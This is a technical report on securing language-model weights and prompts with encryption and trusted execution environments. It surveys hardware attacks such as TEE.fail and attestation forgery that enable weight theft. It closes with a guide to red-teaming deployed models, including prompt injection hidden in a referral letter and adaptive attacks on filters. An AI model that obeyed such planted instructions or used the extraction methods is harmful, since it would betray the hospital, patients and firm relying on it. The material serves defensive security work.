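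Both methods aim to compute the same answer as the ordinary model. If a cleverly worded prompt gets the ordinary model to explain how to build a weapon, it will probably work on the encrypted version too. Any refusals the firm trained into the weights still apply, but its staff can no longer read the prompt or the answer, and its usual filters can't check them. The firm could run a filter on the encrypted data and use the result to blank out harmful answers, but this would take even more computation, and the firm still couldn't review the conversation afterwards.

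Encryption doesn't stop a customer from copying the model through its answers, because the customer has to be able to decrypt them. Jayashankar and colleagues exclude this kind of theft from their threat model for that reason. The low speed of encrypted computation would hinder anyone who needs millions of answers, but it would hinder honest customers just as much. The firm can still limit the number of requests per account, but it can't check the encrypted requests for suspicious patterns.

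Most of these systems also assume an "honest but curious" server operator, one that follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can. A dishonest operator could run a smaller, cheaper model than the one the customer paid for and return a correctly encrypted answer. Homomorphic encryption alone would not let the customer detect the substitution.

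## Running the model inside a trusted execution environment

The firm can run the model inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) to stop the cloud administrator from copying the weights out of memory. A TEE computes on unencrypted numbers, so it is far faster than homomorphic encryption, but the firm has to trust the chip makers.

### From an encrypted file to a running model

The firm would probably use a confidential virtual machine. A virtual machine behaves like a separate computer but shares a physical server with others. A program called the hypervisor controls these machines and can ordinarily read all their memory. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP are processor features that block this access. An older Intel feature, SGX, protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine.

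In the design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic set out, a launch goes roughly like this:

1. The cloud company starts the virtual machine. The processor encrypts the machine's memory with a key that never leaves the chip, and it disables debugging tools that could expose the program's data.
2. As the machine boots, each stage of the software computes a hash of the next stage before starting it. These hashes are called measurements.
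3. The program that will run the model creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private. The hardware then signs an attestation document that contains the measurements and the public key.
4. The program sends this document and the wrapped data key to the firm's KMS. The KMS checks the signature and compares the measurements with a list of versions that the firm has approved.
5. If they match, the KMS unwraps the data key, encrypts it with the temporary public key and sends it back.
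6. The program recovers the data key with its private key, decrypts the weights and loads the model. It can now answer prompts.

All of these messages pass through software that the cloud company controls, but the temporary keys make this safe. Without them, a dishonest administrator could start a genuine TEE, forward its attestation document to the KMS and keep the data key that came back. The administrator can't substitute a different public key, because that would invalidate the signature.

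However, measurements from startup don't show what happens later. Many companies manage their servers with a system called Kubernetes, whose administrators can open a command line inside a running virtual machine. Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026), in *EnclaveX*, point out that administrators can do this on a confidential virtual machine too. Memory encryption doesn't stop an administrator who is inside the protected area, and the startup measurements still match. Their system measures the model-serving program separately, gives the keys only to that program and disables the tools for copying its memory.

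### Extending the protection to a GPU

A confidential virtual machine protects the CPU's memory, but most of the model's computation runs on a GPU. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to protect data on a GPU that has its own TEE.

With a single TEE, only the GPU can obtain the key. The CPU passes along encrypted weights and prompts that it can't read, so the firm doesn't have to trust any software on the CPU. With two TEEs, a protected program on the CPU decrypts the data, re-encrypts it and sends it to the GPU. The firm has to trust more code, but the CPU can do its usual work for a language model, such as splitting prompts into tokens.

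NVIDIA's confidential GPUs, starting with the H100, use two TEEs. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of these GPUs, a dedicated processor on the chip checks the signatures on the GPU's control software before starting it. The GPU and its driver, which runs in the confidential virtual machine, then agree on a shared secret and use keys derived from it to encrypt the data they exchange.

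The GPU also needs its own attestation. The virtual machine sends it a random number, and the GPU returns a signed report containing that number and its measurements, which prevents an attacker from replaying an old report. The virtual machine checks that the signature traces back to NVIDIA, that NVIDIA hasn't revoked the certificate and that the measurements match NVIDIA's published values. In Schambach and colleagues' system, the program gets its keys only after both the CPU and the GPU pass attestation. If the firm's KMS checked only the CPU, the weights could be loaded onto an unprotected GPU.

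Some AI chips have no TEE. A cloud company can attach such a chip to a CPU TEE and block everything else from using it, but the data then travels to the chip unencrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this arrangement is "not airtight".

Sources disagree about whether NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs encrypt their own memory. Chrapek and colleagues say that Blackwell does, but that the older H100 doesn't. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, also describe the weights as encrypted in Blackwell's memory. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, say instead that Blackwell blocks outside access to the memory but stores the data unencrypted. They measured almost no slowdown in the GPU's calculations, which is consistent with unencrypted memory but doesn't prove it. Either design should stop an administrator who has only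 software access, so the difference matters mainly for physical attacks.

### Models that need several GPUs

The firm's 140 GB of weights need at least two 80 GB H100s. A common way to split a model is to give each GPU part of every layer. The GPUs then have to combine their results at each layer for every token. They normally do this over NVLink, a fast direct connection, but the H100 doesn't encrypt NVLink traffic.

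Confidential H100s can send their data through the host computer instead, but this is slow. Chrapek and colleagues cite a limit of 3 GB per second between H100s in separate virtual machines, compared with 40 GB per second without protection. Alternatively, the cloud company can give one customer a whole group of connected GPUs and treat the links between them as private, though this would be wasteful for a firm that needs only two GPUs out of eight.

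Blackwell GPUs encrypt NVLink traffic, and a server's GPUs can be divided among customers in groups of one, two, four or eight. Yin and Wang measured 510 GB per second between two GPUs in one confidential virtual machine. But the cloud company's software controls how the switches route traffic between GPUs, and attestation doesn't cover that software, so the firm has to trust the cloud company to set up the routes correctly.

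The firm might be able to avoid the problem by running the model on a single B200, a Blackwell GPU that had 183 GB of usable memory in Asad and Grunseid's tests. Loading the weights would leave about 43 GB for computation.

### Hiding prompts and hiding weights

A TEE can hide users' data from the companies that run the model, or hide the weights from whoever runs the hardware. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat these as independent goals, and a service may pursue either or both.

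If the firm's KMS releases the data key only to an approved TEE, the cloud administrator can't copy the weights from memory. But if the firm's API server decrypts each prompt before passing it on, the firm can still read and log every prompt. If that server runs outside a TEE, the administrator may be able to read the prompts too.

To hide prompts from the firm as well, the customer's own software has to check the attestation document and then encrypt each prompt with a key that only the TEE can use. The customer also needs some assurance that the program inside the TEE doesn't save or forward the prompt. A service could protect prompts this way with an open model such as Llama, whose weights aren't secret.

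In the hospital deployment, the firm wants to hide the weights from the hospital, which owns the hardware. It can use the same launch procedure, with its own KMS checking a TEE on the hospital's server. The decrypted weights and the data key then stay inside the TEE, so a technician can't simply copy them, as they could if the firm only encrypted the stored file. However, the hospital has physical access to the machine and can attack the hardware directly.

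The hospital worries instead that the firm's program might send patient notes outside the hospital. A TEE doesn't prevent that by itself, but the program's only connection to the outside runs through the hospital's machine, so the hospital can block any traffic that doesn't go to the KMS. The hospital would still have to trust that the program doesn't hide patient data in its encrypted messages to the KMS, which is one reason to inspect the code.

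As with homomorphic encryption, hiding prompts from the firm means its staff can't review them for abuse. Automatic filters still work, though, because they can run inside the TEE. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) raises the possibility of running the model only when a safety classifier has approved the request.

### Who vouches for the code inside

Attestation identifies the program in the TEE but does not verify that the program is safe. If the firm approves a program that leaks the weights, the KMS will give that program the key.

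Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore recommend that everyone whose secrets enter the TEE should be able to read the program's source code. The firm and the cloud company could share the code privately, but then customers couldn't check it. Publishing it shouldn't expose the model, because the weights and architecture arrive separately in encrypted form. Keeping the program small gives auditors less to read, and making it general enough to load many different models means the firm rarely has to approve a new version.

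An auditor who has read the source code still doesn't know that the running program matches it. The person who compiled the program, or an attacker who broke into the build server, could have added a few lines first. A reproducible build solves this, because anyone who compiles the same source code gets an identical file. The hospital can build the program itself, compute the expected measurement and compare it with the one in the attestation document.

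Ordinary builds often fail this test because they include details such as the time of compilation. The measurements match only if every step is reproducible, including the final packaging. If the firm can't manage that, an auditor can use software that compares the finished program with the source code, but this takes more work and is easier to get wrong.

Reproducible builds don't help if everyone uses the same compromised tools. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 conference talk about SGX programs whose build tools were downloaded over an unencrypted connection. An attacker on the network could have replaced those tools with malicious versions.

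Some of the code may also belong to the cloud company. In *Mind the Trust Gap*, Biderman, Narayan and Ré built a private chat system for users who don't trust their cloud provider. They tested it on Microsoft's Azure, where the confidential virtual machine included closed-source code, so they acknowledge that users of the demonstration still had to trust Azure.

Customers who distrust a cloud company also won't want it to check the attestation documents. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) announced that some Google Cloud customers could use Intel's verification service instead. On an Intel server, this puts a lot of trust in Intel, which both makes the chip and checks its attestation.

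### How much speed the firm would lose

Running a model in a TEE reduces its throughput, the number of tokens it processes in a given time, by anywhere from almost nothing to more than half. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, found a loss of 15% for one model and 17% for another. They report these losses as 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide the difference by the lower, confidential throughput. Their figures are useful for budgeting because a firm that loses 15% of its throughput needs 17.7% more GPUs to make up for it.

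| Study | Hardware and software | Model | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | Intel CPUs, one socket | Llama 2 | Under 10% of throughput; under 20% more latency |
| Chrapek and colleagues | Intel CPUs, two sockets, TDX | Llama 2 | 12–24% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | One H100 | Llama 2 7B | 4–8% of throughput |
| Biderman and colleagues | H100 | 3B and 32B models | 22% and 0.3% of queries per second |
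| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Mistral-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B | 15% and 17% of throughput; first token 22% and 28% later |
| Schambach and colleagues | One H200 | Llama 3.1 8B | 35–63% of throughput |
| Yin and Wang | One B300 | Several, mostly 26B to 35B | 13–27% of throughput |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, standard software | Qwen3-8B | 34–39% of throughput |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, modified software | Qwen2.5-72B, compressed | Usually about 1% of throughput; 6.5% at worst |
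| Asad and Grunseid | Four and eight B200s, tuned | MiniMax-M2.7 (229B) | About 1.5% and 3% of throughput |

A trusted execution environment hardly slows the GPU's own calculations. In Yin and Wang's tests, large matrix multiplications ran at 99.8% of normal speed. Most of the slowdown on a single GPU comes from the connection between the CPU and the GPU.

The CPU sends the GPU many small commands for each step of generation, and in confidential mode every command crosses an encrypted channel. Asad and Grunseid found that this added about 12 microseconds per command. One of their models needed about 185 commands per step, which accounts for the extra 2.3 milliseconds they measured on a step that normally took 4.5. Throughput fell by a third. Software can avoid most of this delay by recording a series of commands and sending them all at once. In a simplified test, this cut the duration from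 2.41 times normal to 1.04 times.

To save time, the software that serves language models also copies finished tokens back to the CPU while the GPU starts its next step. In confidential mode, this copying holds up the program that should be preparing that step. Yin and Wang turned the overlap off, which raised one model's throughput from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second, compared with 4,522 without protection. They attribute nearly all of the loss in another test to small copies like these and rule out delays from sending commands, so the two studies disagree about the exact cause.

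Asad and Grunseid kept the overlap but moved the waiting to a separate part of the program. They say this cuts the loss on one GPU from 35–39% to under 1%. This comparison somewhat overstates the improvement, because the high figure comes from an 8B model and the low one from a 72B model. A larger model spends longer on each step, so a fixed delay matters less.

Model size and workload probably explain much of the remaining variation. Schambach and colleagues ran a small model on a fast GPU, with prompts and answers of only 128 tokens. The loss was 63% when the GPU handled one request at a time and 35% when it handled 64 together. Asad and Grunseid tested eight B200s, where encrypted NVLink traffic adds to the overhead, and measured a loss of 14% with 256-token answers and about 3% with 2,048-token answers.

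The Blackwell results need independent confirmation, because both studies come from companies that sell confidential computing, and Yin and Wang ran most of their tests only once. For the firm's 70B model on one B200, a loss of a few percent seems achievable with well-tuned software, but a loss of up to a third wouldn't be surprising with standard software. Wang and colleagues suggest starting with 15–25% spare capacity and then testing with real traffic, which seems sensible.

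Confidential mode also delays startup. In Yin and Wang's test, a B300 took 287 seconds to load a 59 GiB model with standard software. A loader that sent the data through several encrypted channels at once cut this to 8.4 seconds. Biderman and colleagues' system also took 2 to 6 seconds to complete attestation before the first message of a private chat.

The hospital could run its copy on CPUs alone, since CPU TEEs are more mature and can be cheaper for small models with few users. But the firm's model is probably too large for this. When Chrapek and colleagues ran Llama 2 70B across two CPU sockets, it took longer than their target of 200 milliseconds per token, roughly human reading speed.

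### What companies offer

Apple uses this kind of system to protect users' data. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a service for requests that need a larger model than an iPhone can run, meant to prevent even Apple from reading them. The service began in 2024 on Apple's own chips. In June 2026, Apple announced that the service would also run in Google's data centres, on Intel CPUs with TDX and NVIDIA GPUs.

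Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says the company supplements confidential computing with other protections. Apple keeps a tamper-evident record of all the Google hardware in the service. For components that could leak user data if compromised, it requires attestation based on chips from at least two independent vendors. Apple devices accept only software that Apple has approved, and Apple says it will publish all the compiled programs for inspection. It planned to phase in the full set of protections during a summer preview.

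Outsiders can check some of this. MacRumors' *Apple Shares Private Cloud Compute Virtual Research Environment, Provides Bounties for Vulnerabilities* (2024) reports that Apple released tools for inspecting and running the original Private Cloud Compute software on a Mac. Apple published the source code for only some components, so researchers must examine the rest in compiled form, which is much slower.

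Cohere also focuses on protecting users' data. Its Model Vault Encrypted service runs models in a TEE that covers both the CPU and the GPU. According to Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer*, the customer's software checks the attestation first and refuses to connect if the TEE is running unexpected code. The software then encrypts the prompt with a key from inside the TEE. Cohere never receives the decryption key, so it can't read the prompt or the answer.

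Lugani and Narjala describe Google Cloud's confidential virtual machines, which customers can use to protect either private prompts or sensitive models, and free software that encrypts prompts all the way to the TEE. In June 2026, Google was offering a preview of these machines with NVIDIA's RTX PRO 6000 GPUs. The invented firm would need at least two of these GPUs, because each has only 96 GB of memory. The GPUs also lack NVLink, so the two halves of the model would have to exchange data over a slower connection.

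In June 2025, Anthropic described a small program, called the loader, that would be the only part of its system able to decrypt weights or prompts on the servers that run Claude. Most of the other software on those servers would stay outside the protected area, where engineers could change it often without putting the weights at risk. The loader would run only code that several engineers had reviewed and a secure build server had signed.

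Anthropic called this early research and said it was too soon to predict what products might come of it. Some of the chips it used didn't fully support confidential computing, and it hadn't found an established way to share encrypted memory with those chips. Until that changed, Anthropic would depend on its cloud providers to secure the hypervisor and the physical data centre.

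## How trusted execution environments fail, and what to check first

A TEE can fail in four ways:

- Someone tampers with the machine itself (a physical attack).
- Other software on the machine infers secrets from clues such as timing or patterns in encrypted memory (a side channel).
- The trusted code has a flaw, either in the firm's own program or in the chip's firmware.
- The firm sets the TEE up badly, for example by leaving a debug mode on or letting the KMS accept an old, vulnerable version.

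### TEE.fail

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues) showed that a hobbyist could defeat Intel's and AMD's server TEEs with less than $1,000 of equipment. Earlier work had put the cost of such an attack at about $170,000. The attack uses an interposer, a small device built from second-hand parts that fits between a memory module and its slot and lets an attacker record the data passing through. The attacker needs physical access to the server and control of its operating system. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a description of the attack as taking three minutes, which presumably excludes the time spent building the equipment.

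On Intel machines, the researchers extracted the key used to authenticate a machine's attestation reports. Anyone with this key can forge a report that a given program is running in a genuine TEE, even on a computer without one. The machines had Intel's "UpToDate" status, so a KMS that required the latest patches would still have accepted the forged reports.

The researchers also passed NVIDIA's GPU attestation while running a chat interface for a language model outside any TEE, by presenting a genuine GPU report from a different computer. Only a trustworthy CPU TEE can tie a GPU report to the machine that does the work.

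Researchers extracted signing keys from a confidential virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 processors. These processors can hide a virtual machine's encrypted memory from the hypervisor, but not from someone recording the traffic between the processor and the memory.

An attacker with a forged attestation report, a copy of the encrypted weights and a stolen login for the firm's KMS could request the data key and decrypt the weights on their own computer, without having to read 140 GB through an interposer. They could extract the attestation key used to forge the report from a server they had bought themselves, so guarding the firm's servers wouldn't be enough to prevent the theft.

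### Why the memory encryption revealed the keys

Intel's and AMD's server TEEs use deterministic memory encryption, so writing the same data to the same physical address twice produces the same ciphertext.

Suppose a program keeps writing either "yes" or "no" to one address. The encrypted "yes" might always be 7F3A and the encrypted "no" always C218. An observer can't decrypt either value but can see when one repeats, and a single correct guess reveals the whole sequence. Signing software can leak its key in a similar way, because it looks up values in a small table and the secret key determines which ones. Chuang and colleagues recognised the encrypted table entries and used them to work out an Intel attestation key after observing only one signing operation.

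Intel's earlier SGX for PCs avoided this by mixing in a value that changed with every write. That was practical for 512 MB of protected memory, but server processors protect up to 1 TB. Intel has indicated that it can't change the encryption on current processors through an update, and Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for a hardware fix (*TEE Anchor*, 2026).

Programmers can protect some secrets by storing a changing counter next to them, so the encrypted values don't repeat. One version, quoted in a reader's comment on Schneier's post, uses a 64-bit counter for every 64 bits of data, which would double the memory needed. The firm could do this for its own keys, but it can't rewrite Intel's attestation software.

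Two related attacks from 2025, WireTap and Battering RAM, work on servers with older DDR4 memory, whereas TEE.fail works on DDR5. WireTap, an earlier project by some of the TEE.fail researchers, also works by recognising repeated encrypted values. Battering RAM makes two memory addresses lead to the same physical location, so an attacker can reach protected data through the wrong address. Startup checks miss this because it happens while the machine is running.

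### Attacks that need only software

An attacker who controls the host's software can sometimes learn secrets without physical access to the machine. Running a protected virtual machine one instruction at a time makes its behaviour much easier to observe, so Intel changed TDX to stop a malicious host from doing this. *TDXploit* presents a way around that fix.

On AMD processors without ciphertext hiding, the hypervisor can read a virtual machine's encrypted memory and look for repeated values, as Shen and Qin explain in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026). A timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted model weights through this kind of side channel. The firm's weights are probably less exposed, because they are in GPU memory most of the time and these attacks rely on observing CPU memory. The 32-byte data key passes through CPU memory in a system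 with two TEEs, so it looks like the easier target.

Shen and Qin attacked AMD's attestation. AMD ties each attestation key to a firmware version so that an attacker can't use old, buggy firmware to sign reports for a newer version. The processor derives these keys by repeatedly hashing a root secret. Someone with the secret for one version can compute the secrets for older versions, but not newer ones. Shen and Qin extracted the root secret from EPYC Milan, the first generation of processors with SEV-SNP, so they could forge reports for any version. They needed control of the host and its stored firmware, but not physical access.

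AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* describes the first step as a legacy attack that newer firmware has prevented since 2021. AMD also told the researchers that the second step needed no action because it depends on the first. But an attacker who controls the host can reinstall the old firmware, extract the secret and forge a report that shows the newest version. A minimum-version rule in the KMS can't detect the forgery, so a firm that distrusts its host should refuse Milan processors.

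Minimum versions still matter for other flaws. AMD (2026) published a bulletin in May with firmware fixes for several vulnerabilities in its secure processor and SEV-SNP. One vulnerability could let a host administrator run code on the secure processor, which produces the attestation reports. AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* describes a flaw in newer EPYC processors that may let a malicious hypervisor make a virtual machine lose recent changes to its data.

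| Attack | Access and cost | What the attacker gains | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | Physical access to an Intel server with DDR4 | Secrets from protected memory | Out of scope |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Physical access to a server with DDR4; low-cost interposer | Access to protected memory | Out of scope, according to Intel |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Physical access and control of the operating system; under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys; signing keys from AMD virtual machines | Out of scope for Intel and AMD |
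| MilanLaunchy and BadFuse (2026) | Control of an EPYC Milan host and its firmware | Forged reports for any firmware version | First step fixed in 2021; no action on the second |
| Fabricked (2026) | Control of an AMD host during startup | A way around SEV-SNP's protections | Updates |
| StackWarp (2026) | Control of an AMD host | Corrupted data or hijacked programs in a virtual machine | Updates |

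### Bugs inside and mistakes in the set-up

Even if the chip works perfectly, everything that enters the TEE passes through a host the firm doesn't trust. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a bug in the code that reads prompts or model files could let an attacker run code inside the TEE. The host can also exploit flaws in the program's network software, for example by impersonating the KMS if the software doesn't check certificates properly. Flaws in the Linux kernel or in PyTorch, a common library for running models, also endanger the TEE. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, recommends leaving out anything the model doesn't need, such as a command line, remote login and tools for installing software.

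Outsiders have found many flaws in CPU TEEs, but NVIDIA's GPUs are harder to examine. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) attributes this to a lack of public specifications, proprietary technology and the system's complexity. A shorter list of known GPU flaws may therefore just mean that fewer people have been able to look for them.

If a TEE is set up incorrectly, an attacker may not need to attack the chip. If the program is in debug mode, the attacker can inspect it while it runs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic add that if the key management service (KMS) releases the data key to that program, the attacker can probably decrypt the weights outside the TEE too.

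Old versions cause a subtler problem. Suppose the firm fixes a bug in its model-serving program but forgets to remove the old version from the KMS's approved list. An attacker can run the old version in a real TEE, pass attestation without forging anything, and then use the bug to get the key. Vendors can make a similar mistake. According to the timeline on Unmitigated Risk, SGX.Fail, a 2022 study, found that vulnerable Intel platforms still had trusted status months after the flaws became public.

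The startup measurements can also omit settings or code that affect security. Gloria Z cites an audit of WhatsApp's private AI system in which the security company Trail of Bits stressed this problem. If the measurements don't cover a setting that turns on prompt logging, the program produces the same hash whether or not it logs prompts. Shen and Qin mention BadAML, an attack in which a malicious host inserts code into a virtual machine's kernel through hardware description tables that the startup measurements don't cover.

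Other mistakes are simpler, such as leaving the GPU's protections off or letting the program contact more outside services than it needs. A loose key policy can make all these protections useless, because an attacker who can change the policy doesn't have to defeat the TEE.

### The dispute over physical access

Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) says the company still considers physical attacks of this kind out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no fix for the same reason.

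The vendors' stated scope does include some physical attacks. Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) explain in *Proof of Cloud* that memory encryption is supposed to stop passive attacks, such as reading data from a removed memory module, but not active tampering with an interposer. AMD has also gone beyond its stated scope at least once, releasing firmware updates in December 2025 against a different physical attack. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes the updates as an extra layer of defence.

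Schneier objects that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against." One reader replied that a processor can hardly protect an entire server, which would need tamper-resistant construction like that of a hardware security module. Schneier seems to be right about one of the invented firm's two deployments, and the reader about the other.

In the cloud, the vendors' position is reasonable. The administrator the firm worries about usually works remotely, so can't install an interposer. A technician in the building could, but cameras and locked cages make it harder. Rezabek and colleagues argue that the cloud company would lose far more in reputation and revenue than it could gain from such an attack. But a state intelligence service that had bribed a technician might not care about the cloud company's reputation.

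The vendors' position offers the firm very little at the hospital. The hospital controls the operating system and can open the server at any time, which is all the access TEE.fail requires. The equipment would cost under $1,000, probably far less than the model is worth. The hospital may not want to steal the model, but the firm shouldn't count on the TEE to prevent the theft. The TEE is still useful against a hacker in the hospital's network or an employee who can log in but can't get into the server room.

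Frontier developers have a stricter standard to meet because RAND's requirements for SL4 and SL5 include a TEE with protections against physical attacks, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic. Current Intel and AMD server TEEs don't protect against interposers, so a developer aiming for those levels would have to rely on physical security to prevent those attacks.

### Checking where the machine is

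Ordinary attestation shows which program is running but not where the machine is, so an attacker with a key from their own server might fool the firm's KMS. After TEE.fail, some operators began checking that a machine was in a secure data centre.

Rezabek and colleagues do this with a trusted platform module (TPM), a separate security chip or a virtual version of one. The cloud company certifies the TPM, and the method links the TPM's evidence to the TEE's report to show that both come from the same machine. They built a prototype on Google Cloud with Intel TDX. AMD's SEV-SNP doesn't yet provide all the measurements the method needs.

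Sakurai's proposal is simpler. Each processor has a unique ID that a verifier can find in its attestation evidence. The organisation that runs the machine signs a certificate for that ID, and the KMS checks that the two match. A forged report from the attacker's own server would fail because the stolen key belongs to a processor with a different ID. The check added about 5 milliseconds in a prototype. Generating the TPM evidence for the other method takes 300 to 550 milliseconds. AMD and Intel have comparable schemes, but AMD's is mainly for cloud companies and Intel's covers only Intel processors.

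Neither proposal protects a machine inside the approved data centre if an attacker can physically reach it. A software attack on an approved machine could also defeat Sakurai's check, because someone who extracted the root secret from an approved Milan server could presumably forge reports carrying that server's ID.

Location checks also do little to protect the hospital's copy. They would confirm that the server belongs to the hospital, but the hospital is the party that can tamper with it. The firm could ask the hospital to put the server in a guarded data centre run by someone else, but then patient notes would leave the building.

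### What a working TEE still allows

Even when a TEE works perfectly, the model inside it still responds to anyone who has permission to use it, including a customer who wants to copy or misuse it.

If the service also hides prompts from the firm, the firm's staff can't compare suspicious conversations or find out why a filter missed one. Gloria Z argues that privacy and misuse prevention don't have to conflict. Every prompt would pass through a safety classifier inside the TEE, and a second private system would decide what to do about any it flagged. The firm could see how much each customer used the service without seeing the conversations.

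This seems workable, but it would probably catch less than automatic checks combined with human review. A classifier may miss a new kind of abuse, and staff who never see real examples will struggle to improve it. Each update would also normally change the program's measurements, so customers would have to approve the new version before using it. The firm could instead let its staff read flagged conversations, as long as customers know the rule and can check the code to confirm that nothing else gets out.

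Attestation also covers only one virtual machine at a time. Gloria Z points out that an operator could run an approved machine with safety checks alongside another without them. The firm can prevent this for its own model by having its KMS withhold the data key from any program that lacks the classifier. That wouldn't work for an open model such as Llama, which needs no key.

### A checklist for judging a TEE deployment

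A bad answer to one of the early questions can make the later ones irrelevant, so the order matters.

1. Find out who can physically reach the machine. If the firm wants to keep the weights from those same people, a current Intel or AMD server TEE isn't enough.
2. Identify the exact CPU and GPU models and compare their firmware with the vendors' latest security bulletins. Refuse processors such as EPYC Milan if the host isn't trustworthy, and have the KMS enforce minimum versions for the rest.
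3. Start the program in debug mode and request the data key. The KMS should refuse. Repeat the test with a retired version of the program, with the GPU's confidential mode off and with an old attestation report.
4. List everyone who can use the decryption key or edit its policy, including anyone who could take over the cloud account.
5. Ask what proves that the machine is in a guarded building, and whether the KMS checks this before it releases the key.
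6. Change an environment variable, a launch option and a configuration file, one at a time. If the measurements stay the same, find out whether that setting could expose weights or prompts.
7. Look for open ports, remote login and unnecessary software inside the TEE. Check which outside services the program can contact and whether it verifies their certificates.
8. Have someone outside the firm rebuild the program from its source code and compare the result with the attested measurements.
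9. If the service promises private prompts, confirm that the customer's software refuses to send anything until it has verified a fresh report.
10. Ask which misuse checks run inside the TEE, who can read a flagged conversation and how the firm would cut off an abusive account.

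## Testing a deployed model by attacking it

Neither encryption nor a TEE limits what a customer can ask the model to do. The firm can train the model to refuse dangerous requests and put filters around it, but nobody can work out from the design how often a clever prompt will get through, so someone has to attack the model and count how many attacks succeed.

### Three jobs with one name

Companies use the term "adversarial testing" for three rather different jobs, so a firm that has paid for one can easily think it has had all three.

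One way to test a deployed model is to attack its behaviour. Testers ask for things the model should refuse, or hide instructions in something it reads. At a hospital, for example, a tester might hide an instruction to cancel an appointment in a referral letter, then check whether the model follows it when a doctor asks only for a summary.

Testers can also attack the safeguards around the model, such as filters, monitoring and limits on each account. A filter is often a smaller model that labels prompts or answers as safe or unsafe. Customers use the model with its filters on, so testers should attack that combination first. They can then repeat the attacks with the filters off to see how much the firm relies on them, which matters if the hospital's copy runs without filters.

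In a penetration test, the testers act as attackers. They might start with an ordinary employee's password and look for a way to copy the weights, edit the key policy or read stored prompts. AI models can do some of this work. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) described using frontier models to search its own research platform for configuration mistakes.

| What the testers attack | Threats they can reveal | Threats they will miss |
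|---|---|---|
| The model's behaviour | Harmful answers; obedience to instructions hidden in documents | Theft of the weights or keys |
| The safeguards | Prompts that get past the filters; abuse that sets off no alarm | Theft of the weights or keys; failures in any copy that runs without the safeguards |
| The systems that hold the weights | Routes to the weights, keys and logs | Harmful answers to customers who have permission to use the model |

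Testers who attack the safeguards can also check whether the account limits would stop a customer from copying the model through its answers.

### How to run a test

1. Define the forbidden outcome so precisely that two people would agree on whether it had happened. "The model behaves unsafely" is too vague. "The model sends part of a patient's record to an address outside the hospital" is something software can check.
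2. Decide what access the attacker has. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, distinguish attackers who see only the model's answers, attackers who also see the probabilities behind them, and attackers who have the weights. An ordinary API customer sees only answers, but a thief with the hospital's copy would have everything. The testers should also know how the safeguards work, since a determined attacker may find out.
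3. Set a budget in attempts, hours or money, and report it with the result. "Nobody broke it" means little if nobody tried for more than an afternoon. The budget matters for AI attackers too, because AISI found that agents could solve harder tasks when it raised the cap on their computing power.
4. Choose the attacks. A fixed list is cheap and repeatable, so it's good for noticing that an update has broken something. Adaptive attacks use software that tries a prompt, scores the response and revises the prompt. Human testers cost the most but are still the most inventive.
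5. Grade the results. Software can check whether the model cancelled the appointment, but a person or another model has to judge whether an answer would really help somebody make a weapon.
6. Repair what the testers found, then check that ordinary requests still work. A model that refuses everything would pass any test made up only of harmful requests. The index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) therefore measures whether models answer harmless requests as well as whether they refuse harmful ones.
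7. Test again after every change to the model or its safeguards, including a new system prompt (the firm's standing instructions to the model) or a new tool. Some of the attacks should be new to the people who made the repair.

### What 300 failed attacks can prove

If testers make 300 independent attempts and all of them fail, the true success rate could still be above zero. If it were 1%, all 300 attempts would fail with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. At any higher rate, 300 failures would be less likely.

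The firm can therefore put a 95% upper bound of about 1% on the success rate. The exact bound is the value of *p* for which (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, which is 0.994%. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives a quick approximation. If one of the 300 attempts had succeeded, the bound would rise to about 1.6%.

Even if each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 500 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99%. The table gives the same calculation for other success rates. The 0.5% and 8.5% rows match the hardest and easiest models to break in a public competition described below.

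| Success rate per attempt | Chance of a success in 10 attempts | In 100 attempts | In 500 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 39% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 92% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 99% |
| 8.5% | 59% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

To hold an attacker with 500 attempts to a 1% chance of success, the firm would need a success rate of about 0.002% per attempt. Showing that with 95% confidence would take roughly 150,000 attempts with no successes. It may be easier to limit the number of attempts. If the firm suspends an account after ten failed attacks, an attacker whose attempts each have a 1% chance of success has about a 10% chance of succeeding per account. However, the attacker can open more accounts, and the firm has to notice the failed attacks.

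### Why real attempts aren't independent

These calculations assume that every attempt has the same chance of success, whatever happened before. This assumption is a useful starting point, but it is false for both testers and attackers.

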